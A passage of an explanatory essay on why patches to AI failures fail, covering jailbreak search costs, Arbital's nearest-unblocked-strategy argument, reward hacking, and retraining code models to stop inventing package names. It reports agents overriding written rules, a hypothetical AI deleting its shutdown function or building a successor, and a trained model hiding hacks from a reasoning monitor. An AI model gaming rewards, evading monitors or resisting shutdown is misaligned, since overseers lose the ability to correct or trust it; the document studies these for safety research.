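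The correction is more useful for predicting what happens after a repair than for estimating how many attempts the first jailbreak takes. If 63 random combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker will need about 16 attempts on average to find one, whether the 63 use one idea or many. But if all 63 depend on the same idea, the developer may be able to stop them together, and the attacker will then have to find something new.

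It is uncertain how well such repairs carry over to other fields. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. That improvement did not extend to the other four fields, where the newer model had at least as many as the old one. Timm and colleagues don't say what changed between the two versions.

They credit the stronger results of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They tested only fixed attacks, written in advance, and not methods that keep adjusting an attack according to the model's responses. Those methods cost more to run but can succeed against models that resist every fixed attack, so an adaptive attacker might need to spend less than the $14,200.

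### What a high price means

None of these tests shows that jailbreaks have run out. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, zero successes is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as high as 0.3%. Out of 100 million combinations, that would be 300,000 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The true number may well be zero, but a test of this size can't distinguish zero from 300,000. The test does show that an attacker using this method would probably have to pay much more than $278.

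Making new jailbreaks hard to find is still useful protection. It deters people with little money or patience and gives the developer more chances to notice an attack in progress. For defences against an adaptive attacker, the effort needed to find a new jailbreak is often a better measure than the missing mass.

But the cost depends on who is searching. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the tools, which someone starting from nothing would have to build. Prizes are also a poor guide to cost. The public challenge paid out about $15 per hour of effort, so many participants must have had reasons other than money. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, but an unclaimed prize would show only that the people who knew about it hadn't found one they were willing to report.

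An attacker also pays to find a jailbreak only once and can then use it repeatedly or share it. At $14,200, a jailbreak that works for a week costs about $2,000 a day, and one that works for a year costs $39 a day. Fast repairs therefore matter as much as strong filters, and a method like Peng and colleagues' is more valuable behind a filter that already makes each new family of jailbreaks expensive to find. An attacker can also avoid the models that are expensive to jailbreak. Somebody who wants help with explosives and can't jailbreak Claude can turn to Grok, so for dangers that any of the four models could assist with, the cost that matters is that of jailbreaking the cheapest one to break.

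If failures are running out, each repair should make the next jailbreak harder to find. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, testers who found high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system spent 33 hours on average, and the tester who found the vulnerability in the final version spent 30. Six discoveries are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that jailbreaks were taking longer to find.

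## Patches on systems that pursue a goal

People who look for jailbreaks search for whatever a system's filters miss. A system that pursues a goal can search in a similar way without any attacker. If it picks the plan that best serves its goal, and its developers forbid that plan, it will pick the next best, which may do just as much harm.

### An AI that makes people happy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out this argument. Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about the risks of advanced AI. The article's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first the AI does pleasant things, such as telling jokes and helping people take out the rubbish. After its programmers give it more computing power, it can consider more options and starts planning to give people heroin.

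The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing one that isn't prohibited. They then find a description that covers the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. After further patches, it plans to pay people to do it, and then to advertise to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Once the programmers have penalised that too, the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable, until nobody can edit its goal against its will. Then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

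One line describes the AI's choice in every round:

chosen plan = the plan with the highest score U, among all plans the AI can think of that are not in B

B is the set of plans that the patches rule out. Giving people heroin scores highly because it produces the brain states that U counts as happiness, so the goal itself ranks a harmful plan near the top. Cocaine produces similar brain states and scores almost as well. The patch rules out plans in which "the AI administers heroin" but doesn't cover whatever makes heroin harmful, so cocaine stays outside B. Given these three premises, the AI will choose cocaine. Each new patch enlarges B, but the AI can also think of more plans as it becomes more capable.

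The word "nearest" is a little misleading. The AI picks the plan it scores next highest, which resembles the blocked plan only if similar plans tend to have similar scores. A programmer who had just banned heroin could have guessed that the AI would switch to cocaine. The last plan in the story has the same effect on the brain, but the programmer would not have found it by going through a list of drugs.

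### What a patch does to the other failures

When errors are accidental, blocking one usually leaves the others about as likely as before. If a website suppresses one invented book title and shows nothing in its place, the model is no more likely to invent a different title for the next reader. But in the happiness example, the system has almost no chance of choosing the cocaine plan while heroin is available, because heroin always ranks higher. Banning heroin raises that chance to nearly 100%.

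Estimates that work for a long tail of errors fail when the system pursues a goal. Suppose the programmers had run the AI 100 times before the first patch, and it had planned to use heroin every time. No failure appears exactly once in this sample, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, and a blocklist with one entry looks complete. But once they add that entry, the next failure is certain to be a new one.

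The damage also depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and every harmful plan scores higher than every harmless one. The system thinks of n plans at random and carries out the best, so it does harm whenever at least one of the n is harmful. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n. The developers then find a patch that blocks 99% of the harmful plans:

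| Plans considered | Chance of harm without the patch | Chance of harm with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The patch cuts the harm a hundredfold for a system that considers ten plans. But a system that considers 100 times as many plans is as dangerous with the patch as the first system was without it.

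These figures depend heavily on the assumption that harmful plans score highest. If harm were unrelated to the score, the chance of harm after the patch would stay at about one in a million, however many plans the system considered. So the argument applies to goals where whatever makes a plan harmful also raises its score, and considering more plans is not dangerous in itself.

### Patch resistance

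Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls problems of this kind patch-resistant. Someone who uses the term expects that the obvious quick fixes will fail and that the problem will come back in another form. The term doesn't imply that no solution exists, and people who understand the problem better may still find one that works.

Arbital traces most alleged cases to two causes. One is that some actions are useful for almost any goal, such as staying switched on. Suppose developers give an AI a shutdown function, and it deletes the function because it can achieve more while running. They penalise the deletion, so it writes a program that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a second AI to carry on its work while it is off.

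The other cause is that the developers wrote down a simple goal, but what people want is complicated. An AI that tries to produce smiles might propose pinning people's lips back. If its developers redirect it to the brain states behind smiling, it proposes heroin. Each correction adds one detail of what people want and leaves out many others, so the best plan under the corrected goal is extreme in some other way.

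Arbital also concludes that if developers had to keep patching a system until it worked, the patches will probably fail when the system becomes much more capable. The table above illustrates this. The prediction is about future systems, so the evidence for it has to come from weaker ones.

### Where the premises hold

Arbital lists conditions under which the argument doesn't apply. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight is strategically equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to ban bad moves one by one. A patch can also fail in chess if the program's judgement is poor. If an early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for bad reasons, it might move the queen to the left edge once that was forbidden.

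The premises held fairly well in a wargame of the early 1980s, for which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets. Each fleet had to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers didn't like this and slowed the swapping for the 1982 tournament. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, so it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

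Eurisko searched explicitly for designs that would win. In a comment on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano objects that sensible developers wouldn't build a powerful AI that way. He says a system that maximises a stated goal minus a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed". He therefore takes the argument as a reason to build something else, and doubts the problem will come up in practice. The page's author replied that even Christiano's preferred design, in which the AI does what people would approve of, would probably end up maximising something.

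Language models have made this disagreement more concrete. Nobody writes a goal into them as a formula, and a reader commenting on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argues that these theoretical problems "basically don't matter" for how present models behave. But developers train models with rewards for finishing tasks, then deploy them as agents that keep trying when something blocks them.

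### How hard present models search

In some tests, agents look for a way round a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule in the documentation. Judges examined a sample of 178 runs. The most common violation, found in 52 of them, was using a procedure meant for exceptions after the normal one was blocked. One agent used a procedure meant for payments returned by a bank, although it had just noted what the procedure was for. Agents had opened the relevant section in 99.1% of the 1,016 violations where the rule was in the documentation, so ignorance was rarely the reason. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

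That is close to what the argument predicts, but in other experiments agents gave up their search very easily. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of seven models cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of episodes overall. With one extra sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 they left the test failing and reported the conflict. By the 3/n rule, the rate of cheating under that instruction was probably no more than about 1%.

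Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found something similar with OpenAI's model Astra. The prompt said that Astra was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, and in all 20 runs it secretly used a chess program to choose its moves. When Hoang defined "your own ability" in the prompt as what the model could work out for itself, Astra didn't use the program in any of five runs. Zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but even that would be a large drop from 20 out of 20.

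The models seem to have taken these sentences as information about what the user wanted, whereas a relentless maximiser would have looked for a form of cheating that the sentences didn't mention. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that whether an agent looks for a way around its constraints also depends on circumstances. Its agents broke constraints only when the task was urgent and they had repeatedly found the permitted routes closed. When the task wasn't urgent, they reached the same dead end and refused to continue. The objection to Arbital's argument is therefore right about many present models in many situations, but it is less reassuring about agents that developers train to persist.

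Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how such training changes a model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that required breaking a promise.

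A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. This is good evidence that training with rewards can make a model pursue whatever it thinks earns them, but it may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

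### Training as the search

Displacement can happen even when the model doesn't plan, because training is itself a search that keeps adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) describes how this can move failures out of sight. Each round of training removes the violations that the graders notice, while the others keep earning rewards.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives when a monitor catches only some violations. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns ten points, and the monitor catches it one time in ten and subtracts 50. The shortcut then earns 10 − 5, or five points on average, so training will favour it. If the developers raise the penalty to 200, the shortcut loses ten points on average and training will discourage it. But a version that the monitor catches only one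 time in 50 would still earn 10 − 4, or six points on average, so training would favour that version. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

Google has measured an effect of this kind. Its developers penalise reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, the penalty accidentally reached the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

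During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored the reasoning for words associated with hacking would have thought the penalty was working.

The 61% measures how often certain words occurred, so the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, or 37% of the total. If that share had stayed at 11.2%, the model would have left only 14 of the 126 unmentioned. By this rough calculation, the penalty led the model to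 leave about 32 more hacks unmentioned.

In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. The penalty was therefore probably why the model had stopped mentioning them in the original run. It applied to hacks that the model talked about, and the model continued to hack without saying so.

The result doesn't show that the model had a goal of cheating or meant to hide anything. Training makes any penalised word rarer, whether or not the model can tell why it is penalised. These figures could therefore have come from a model with a secret plan or from one whose writing habits had changed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether it behaves differently.

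Reward hacking also doesn't reliably come with worse behaviour elsewhere. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained several open models that consistently learned to hack. Some models and runs showed wider misbehaviour, such as disrupting a monitor, but others did not.

Google's figures also affect how much we can conclude from a falling count of failures. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging if the testers found cheating by inspecting what the models did. But if they relied on what the models wrote about their actions, the count could have fallen for the same reason as Google's 61%.

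### Learning from the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI should treat patches as examples to learn from. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes about and knocks over a white vase. Its owner patches it by forbidding it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one and, after another patch, a red one. The robot could infer from what the patches have in common that it shouldn't break vases, instead of obeying a growing list of bans.

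Armstrong points out that even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any room and any light. The hope is that a system with enough patches could infer restrictions very different from those it had been given. If that worked, a patch would change how the system judged plans nobody had thought of, rather than just adding an entry to a blocklist.

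One reason for doubt, given on Arbital's page, is that people have a single word for "poisonous", but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape that a few labelled examples won't convey. The same may be true of "harmful". This objection is somewhat weaker for language models, which were trained on an enormous amount of human writing and already have a good grasp of such words. The two experiments in which a clarifying sentence stopped the cheating suggest that models can also act on this knowledge.

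They may not do so reliably. In 87 of the 98 rule violations that judges examined in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. Those agents had the information that Armstrong's robot would need, and acted against it. Baum argues that training with rewards can teach a system to treat safety rules as obstacles to get round, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Armstrong saw a related danger, that the system might learn to manipulate whoever writes the patches. So the proposal needs a system that already tends to care what the patches are for, and adding more patches won't make it care.

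### Acting only within approved categories

Arbital proposes instead that an AI should choose only from categories of plan that people have approved, which is an allowlist for actions. In the happiness example, the allowlist would permit telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, and it would exclude every kind of drug without anyone having to name one. If the AI became more capable and thought of altering people's brains, the allowlist would already exclude that plan because nobody had approved it, whereas a blocklist would need a new entry.

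The drawback is that the AI can't use a good new plan until somebody has approved its category. Arbital's page also considers an AI that keeps checking new kinds of plan with its users. This would reduce the drawback, but the page warns against relying on such checks to make up for a badly chosen goal.

An allowlist of actions is also harder to write than one for package names. A registry shows whether a package exists, but a category of actions such as "help people" or "edit the program's code" covers both good and bad plans. For example, a coding agent can cheat by editing the program to recognise the tests and print the expected answers. If the approved categories are this broad, the system can continue its search inside them. Narrow categories avoid this, but they suit a system with a few routine jobs much better than a general assistant.

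### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less serious failure. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 2026, OpenAI tried both a ban and a change to the training.

The habit was strongest when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the models' answers as training data.

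OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had, despite never having a Nerdy setting. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction prohibits mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question.

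The ban is easier to make work than the patches on the happiness AI. Mentioning a goblin doesn't help the model answer a programming question, so banning goblins doesn't push it toward a substitute. The list of creatures also ends with a general category, which covers animals that OpenAI hadn't yet noticed in the answers. A ban may well be enough for a harmless habit like this.

The instruction does not remove the cause, however. While the reward was in place, training kept producing the habit, and each new model would have needed the instruction again. Removing the reward should make later models mention all such creatures less often, including ones nobody had listed, though OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the change. GPT-5.5 still has the habit, and OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

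## Retraining a code model to stop inventing packages

OpenAI had found a reward that favoured the goblins, so it could remove the cause. Nobody has found a similar single cause for invented package names, so a developer who wants fewer of them has to retrain a finished model. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues try this with a method they call Adaptive Unlearning.

### Why a list of names to forget doesn't work

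Researchers developed unlearning to make a model forget something specific, such as a private document in its training data. The developer collects the text to forget, called the forget set, and trains the model to make that text less likely. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which takes the adjustment that would teach the model a text and applies it in reverse.

Nobody can write the forget set for invented packages in advance, because people can ask an endless range of coding questions and the names appear only when somebody asks. Training also changes which names the model invents and which questions lead it to invent them. A forget set of the names found so far would be a blocklist stored in the model's weights, and the model could invent different names instead.

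A method called Partial Model Collapse has the same limitation, because it needs a fixed set of prompts. Models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose variety. This method causes that loss deliberately by training a model on selected answers until it gives little else. Adaptive Unlearning adds a way to keep finding new failures, and it treats valid package names differently from invented ones within a single answer.

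### The training loop

The model first writes code for each of 20 prompts, then answers two questions about which packages the code requires and which would be useful for the task. A program checks every package name in the answers against a saved copy of PyPI. It then labels each token (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) as part of a valid name, part of an invented name, or neither.

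The model trains on these labelled answers several times before it writes new ones. The new answers come from the changed model, so if it has replaced a suppressed name with another invented one, the replacement will appear in them and the oracle will label it in the next round.

A prompt counts as exhausted when the model's sampled answers to it contain no invented names, or after five rounds. The model then rewords the prompt, keeping the task and the libraries it needs, and the loop continues. It rewords the original prompt each time, so that errors don't build up. The test for exhaustion is lenient. If it uses the five samples that the model writes in a round, then even when none contain an invented name, the 95% confidence limit on the rate of answers with inventions is 45%. This does little harm, because the reworded prompt tests the same task again.

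### The three parts of the loss

Training minimises this sum:

loss = 1.00 × CE(valid names) + 1.25 × NPO(invented names) + 1.00 × CE(all other tokens)

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, summed over the tokens. Lowering it makes those tokens more likely, so the first term reinforces real package names that the model already writes, without anyone having to supply the right answers.

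NPO stands for negative preference optimisation, and it suppresses the invented names. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an invented name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO term is then:

−log σ(−β · log r) = log(1 + r^β)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the constant β controls the strength of suppression. The term falls as r falls, and its slope with respect to log r, β · r^β / (1 + r^β), also shrinks. For β = 1, the slope is 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the name has become 100 times less likely. Gradient ascent has a slope of 1 throughout, so it keeps lowering the probability of names that the model has almost stopped writing, which can damage other abilities.

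The third term keeps the rest of the answer steady. An early version of the method left it out, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes never stopped writing. Because the model writes new text in every round, the term keeps it close to its own recent output, and the model could still drift slowly over many rounds. Spracklen and colleagues instead describe the term as an anchor to the original model.

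In one example, the model was asked for a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first it recommended packages called wsgi and asgi, neither of which was in the registry. During training the probability of both fell towards zero, while two valid names, uvicorn and wsgiref, went from very unlikely to almost certain.

### Results on two models

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The coding score in the table is the percentage of problems a model solved on its first attempt, averaged across four benchmarks.

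| Method | Invented names, 7B | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| NPO alone | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
| Partial Model Collapse | 11.84% | 51.65 | 16.66% | 67.82 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

Adaptive Unlearning cut the rate of invented package names by 88% on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. These rates count every invented name, including any that appeared only after retraining, so the reductions already account for new names replacing old ones.

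The smaller model's higher coding score is weak evidence that the training improved its coding. Most of the gain came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, on which the model solved 11 more than before. The larger model solved 13 fewer HumanEval problems, and its scores on the other three benchmarks also fell. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the larger model got worse at coding because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, which fragments the training signal, but they didn't test this. For that model, gradient ascent is a serious alternative, since it halved the rate of invented names with almost no loss in coding performance.

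The comparison also somewhat favours Adaptive Unlearning, which used much more training. Gradient ascent made ten passes over a single set of samples, while Adaptive Unlearning's settings allowed for ten sets with 20 passes over each. On the smaller model, Adaptive Unlearning's learning rate was also five times that of gradient ascent.

### Which parts matter

Training with six rewordings of each prompt lowered the smaller model's rate on held-out prompts to 3.9%, compared with 12.7% when it trained only on the original wording. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 12.7% figure as 10.7%.) With ten rewordings, the rate rose to 6.3%.

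Repeated passes over the same samples also helped. The rate was 13.8% with one pass per round, 4.0% with 14 and 5.7% with 20. The main run used six rewordings and 20 passes. If its other settings matched those of these experiments, much the same training produced rates of 2.56%, 3.9% and 5.7%, and the headline figure of 2.56% is the lowest. For runs that reached their time limit, the paper reports the checkpoint with the best results, and it doesn't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose that checkpoint.

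On the smaller model, reinforcing valid names without suppressing invented ones left the rate of invented packages at 12.06%, and suppressing without reinforcing left it at 12.42%. The full method, which does both, brought it down to 2.56%, but much of that gap may come from the variants' lighter training rather than from combining the two techniques. The first variant made only five passes per round and the second made ten, both at a fifth of the full method's learning rate.

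The larger model allows a better comparison for suppression because the suppression-only variant and the full method both made 20 passes. Suppression alone brought the rate of invented names down to 7.11%, close to the full method's 6.13%, but the coding score dropped to 61.97. On this evidence, suppression removes most of the invented names, and reinforcement mainly protects the model's other abilities. However, the suppression variant used a higher learning rate, which may have caused some of the drop in coding score.

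In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar three-part loss under more consistent conditions. Their method, BOUND, locates the five parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented names and trains a small add-on for each. When they removed the term that rewards valid names, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%, and one of their three models stopped naming packages. When they instead removed the suppression term, 56% of the packages named were invented, compared with 15% for the complete method.

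### What 40 test prompts can show

Spracklen and colleagues chose their 20 training prompts because the original models invented many package names in response to them. For the test, they had ChatGPT write two variants of each prompt. The model never trained on these 40 variants, but they describe the same 20 tasks as the training prompts and every rewording in the training loop. The results are good evidence that the training carries over to new wording. They don't show whether the model would invent fewer names for a task it had never trained on, since it could have done well by learning which packages exist for those 20 tasks.

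Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They edited each model using 50 prompts and tested it on between 409 and 934 others, all of which had often led to invented packages. The share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell from 44% to 15%, so training on a few tasks can help with many others. But when they asked the edited models for code instead of a list of packages, the share fell only from 26% to 23%.

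The same weakness could affect Adaptive Unlearning, because its reported rate comes from the model's answers to the two questions about packages. The model's probabilities when writing code hardly changed, which Spracklen and colleagues take as a sign that the training did not disrupt ordinary coding. But it may also mean that the import lines changed very little.

They also argue that the training was well targeted, because answers about packages shifted about 18 times as much as code did. They measured the shift by KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after training. On the same model, all three rival methods had higher ratios, from about 41 to 60. Answers to general instructions shifted about 70% as much as answers about packages, so the change was less precise than the comparison with code suggests.

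A low rate of invented names can also hide a loss of usefulness. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a fully fine-tuned model invented no packages in its install commands because it named no packages at all. The retrained DeepSeek models clearly still name some, but the paper doesn't report how many or how well they suit the task. Djire and colleagues propose a score that would help. It compares a model's suggestions with real packages whose descriptions resemble the task, and an empty answer scores zero.

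The paper also doesn't show that the inventions are running out. It doesn't report how many distinct names or singletons remain after training, so nobody can estimate the missing mass of the remaining inventions or tell whether a short blocklist could stop them. It probably couldn't, because common names appear in the samples more often and so get more training, which would leave mostly rare ones.

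Spracklen and colleagues lacked the computing power to retrain a leading model. Leading models already invent fewer package names on ordinary questions, with rates between 3.6% and 5.0% in Churilov's tests, and it is unclear how much further this training would reduce those rates.

### When an attacker registers the name first

Retraining still helps after an attacker registers an invented package name, when a registry lookup would accept it. A model that has already learned not to write the name will rarely suggest it.

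But if an attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves a copy of the registry, the oracle will label the name as valid and training will reinforce it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. In their web framework example, if an attacker had registered asgi in time, training would have raised its probability along with uvicorn's.

The developer would get no warning. The measured rate of invented names would even fall, because the oracle would no longer count asgi as invented. Removing the malicious package from PyPI wouldn't change the model's weights, so the model would go on recommending the name until somebody retrained it.

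Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of invented names within six months, so a random one is unlikely to be poisoned. But an attacker who knew about the training could poison the names a model invents most often.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved copy of the registry before training for invented names that attackers have registered. It would also help to count a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), as Liu and colleagues do. Attackers usually have to see what a model invents before they can register the names, and by then the cutoff has passed. This protection is incomplete because different models invent some of the same names, so an attacker could collect names from today's models and register them before the next model's cutoff.

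The oracle can also make the opposite mistake and reject valid names. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with packages distributed outside PyPI. It could also happen with modules that come with Python, since Djire and colleagues found that registry lookups often misclassify them as invented. An oracle with this fault would train the model to stop listing valid modules such as json.

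Some training doesn't need a package registry. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, fine-tuned small autocomplete models to fill gaps in existing code. The correct answer was the developer's original line, which doesn't change when someone registers a package. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced the exact line 18.8 percentage points more often on a benchmark of invented methods, parameters, variables and imports. They don't report a separate rate for package names.

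### Retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tested three simpler remedies on two models. The first was retrieval, which adds relevant information to the prompt. They had a language model describe what each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages was good for, then gave the coding model the five descriptions closest to each question. The second was self-refinement, in which the model checks its own package names and tries again, up to five times, if it judges any invalid. The third was ordinary fine-tuning on about 560,000 earlier answers, with the invented names removed.

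| Remedy | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B | Invented names, DeepSeek 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.28% | 16.14% |
| Retrieval | 13.40% | 12.24% |
| Self-refinement | 25.51% | 13.04% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.27% | 2.66% |
| All three | 9.32% | 2.40% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names by far the most, but DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%, although *PackMonitor* reports a much larger drop for it, from 18.3% to 4.3%. Adaptive Unlearning reached a similar rate of invented names on a similar DeepSeek model without this loss, and did so on harder prompts. That is a considerable advance, even though the test was narrow.

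Retrieval does not reliably stop models from inventing packages. Djire and colleagues tried it with eight small models in four programming languages, and it lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of the 32 combinations. Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, gave the best balance between fewer invented packages and useful suggestions. But when the prompts contained made-up package names, retrieval and self-refinement did better than any change to decoding.

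### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding makes invented names impossible, not just unlikely. When the command "pip install" appears in a model's output, *PackMonitor* sets the probability of a token to zero unless it could still lead to one of 706,618 names on PyPI. For example, a model that has written "google-" can't add "protobuf", because "google-protobuf" isn't on the list, so it has to continue with a real name that starts with "google-".

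In tests on five small models, the rate of invented names after this command fell to zero, and answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate. HumanEval scores didn't change, but this is a weak test of side effects because the restriction applies only to install commands, which ordinary programming problems rarely need.

Despite the zero result, the guarantee is limited. The tests didn't include requirements files or agents that carry out a whole coding task. The restriction also doesn't block malicious packages that are on the list, and it may replace an invented name with a real package that doesn't suit the task. It would work well alongside retraining, because it would block the remaining names that don't exist, and the retrained model would be less likely to suggest invented names that an attacker later registers.

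Constrained decoding needs a complete list of valid names. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, applied it to the contents of packages, such as functions and their arguments. They built the rules automatically from each library's documentation, which is often incomplete. Across the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, invented features became rarer in six and more common in three. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine, and each request took about 12 seconds longer. In one case, the restriction stopped a model from using an invented argument in a plotting command, but it then used valid arguments that drew the wrong chart.

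### The ceiling of static analysis

Static analysis tools look for errors in code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues wanted to know how many invented library features such tools could ever detect. They examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each benchmark, and judged whether a static tool could plausibly catch each one.

| Benchmark | Caught for the right reason by existing tools | Within reach of static analysis |
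|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Even in the best case, about 23% of the failures were beyond what better tools could address. Some depended on data available only when the program ran. Others arose because the request didn't specify the type of input, or because the benchmark's test was faulty. These upper limits depend on human judgement about what better tools could do, but two people labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed.

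A registry lookup can fully determine whether a package name exists, so the ceiling doesn't apply there. It would matter to a developer who extended Adaptive Unlearning to invented functions and arguments and used static analysis to check them. At least 23% of the failures on these benchmarks would then pass as valid code, and the training would reinforce them as it does a poisoned package name, even with no attacker involved.

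## Memory-safe languages as a fix at the source

Static analysis misses many invented functions because detecting them requires information outside the code. But a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) can rule out nearly all memory-safety bugs if programmers use a suitable language, such as Rust. Google has been moving Android to such languages since about 2019, so there are several years of figures on how well this works.

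### Using memory after giving it back

A memory-safety bug makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. These four lines of C contain one, known as a use after free:

```
char *name = strdup("Ada");
char *visitor = name;
free(name);
puts(visitor);
```

The first line reserves some memory and puts the name "Ada" in it. The second gives `visitor` the address of that memory. The third gives the memory back, and the fourth prints whatever is at that address. By then the program may have reused the memory for something else, such as a password. If the last line wrote to the memory instead, an attacker might be able to change data that controls what the program does next. A C compiler will build this program with at most a warning. In a large program, the third and fourth lines may be in different files and run in this order only after a rare sequence of events, so testers can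 easily miss the bug.

The same program in Rust doesn't compile:

```
let name = String::from("Ada");
let visitor = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{visitor}");
```

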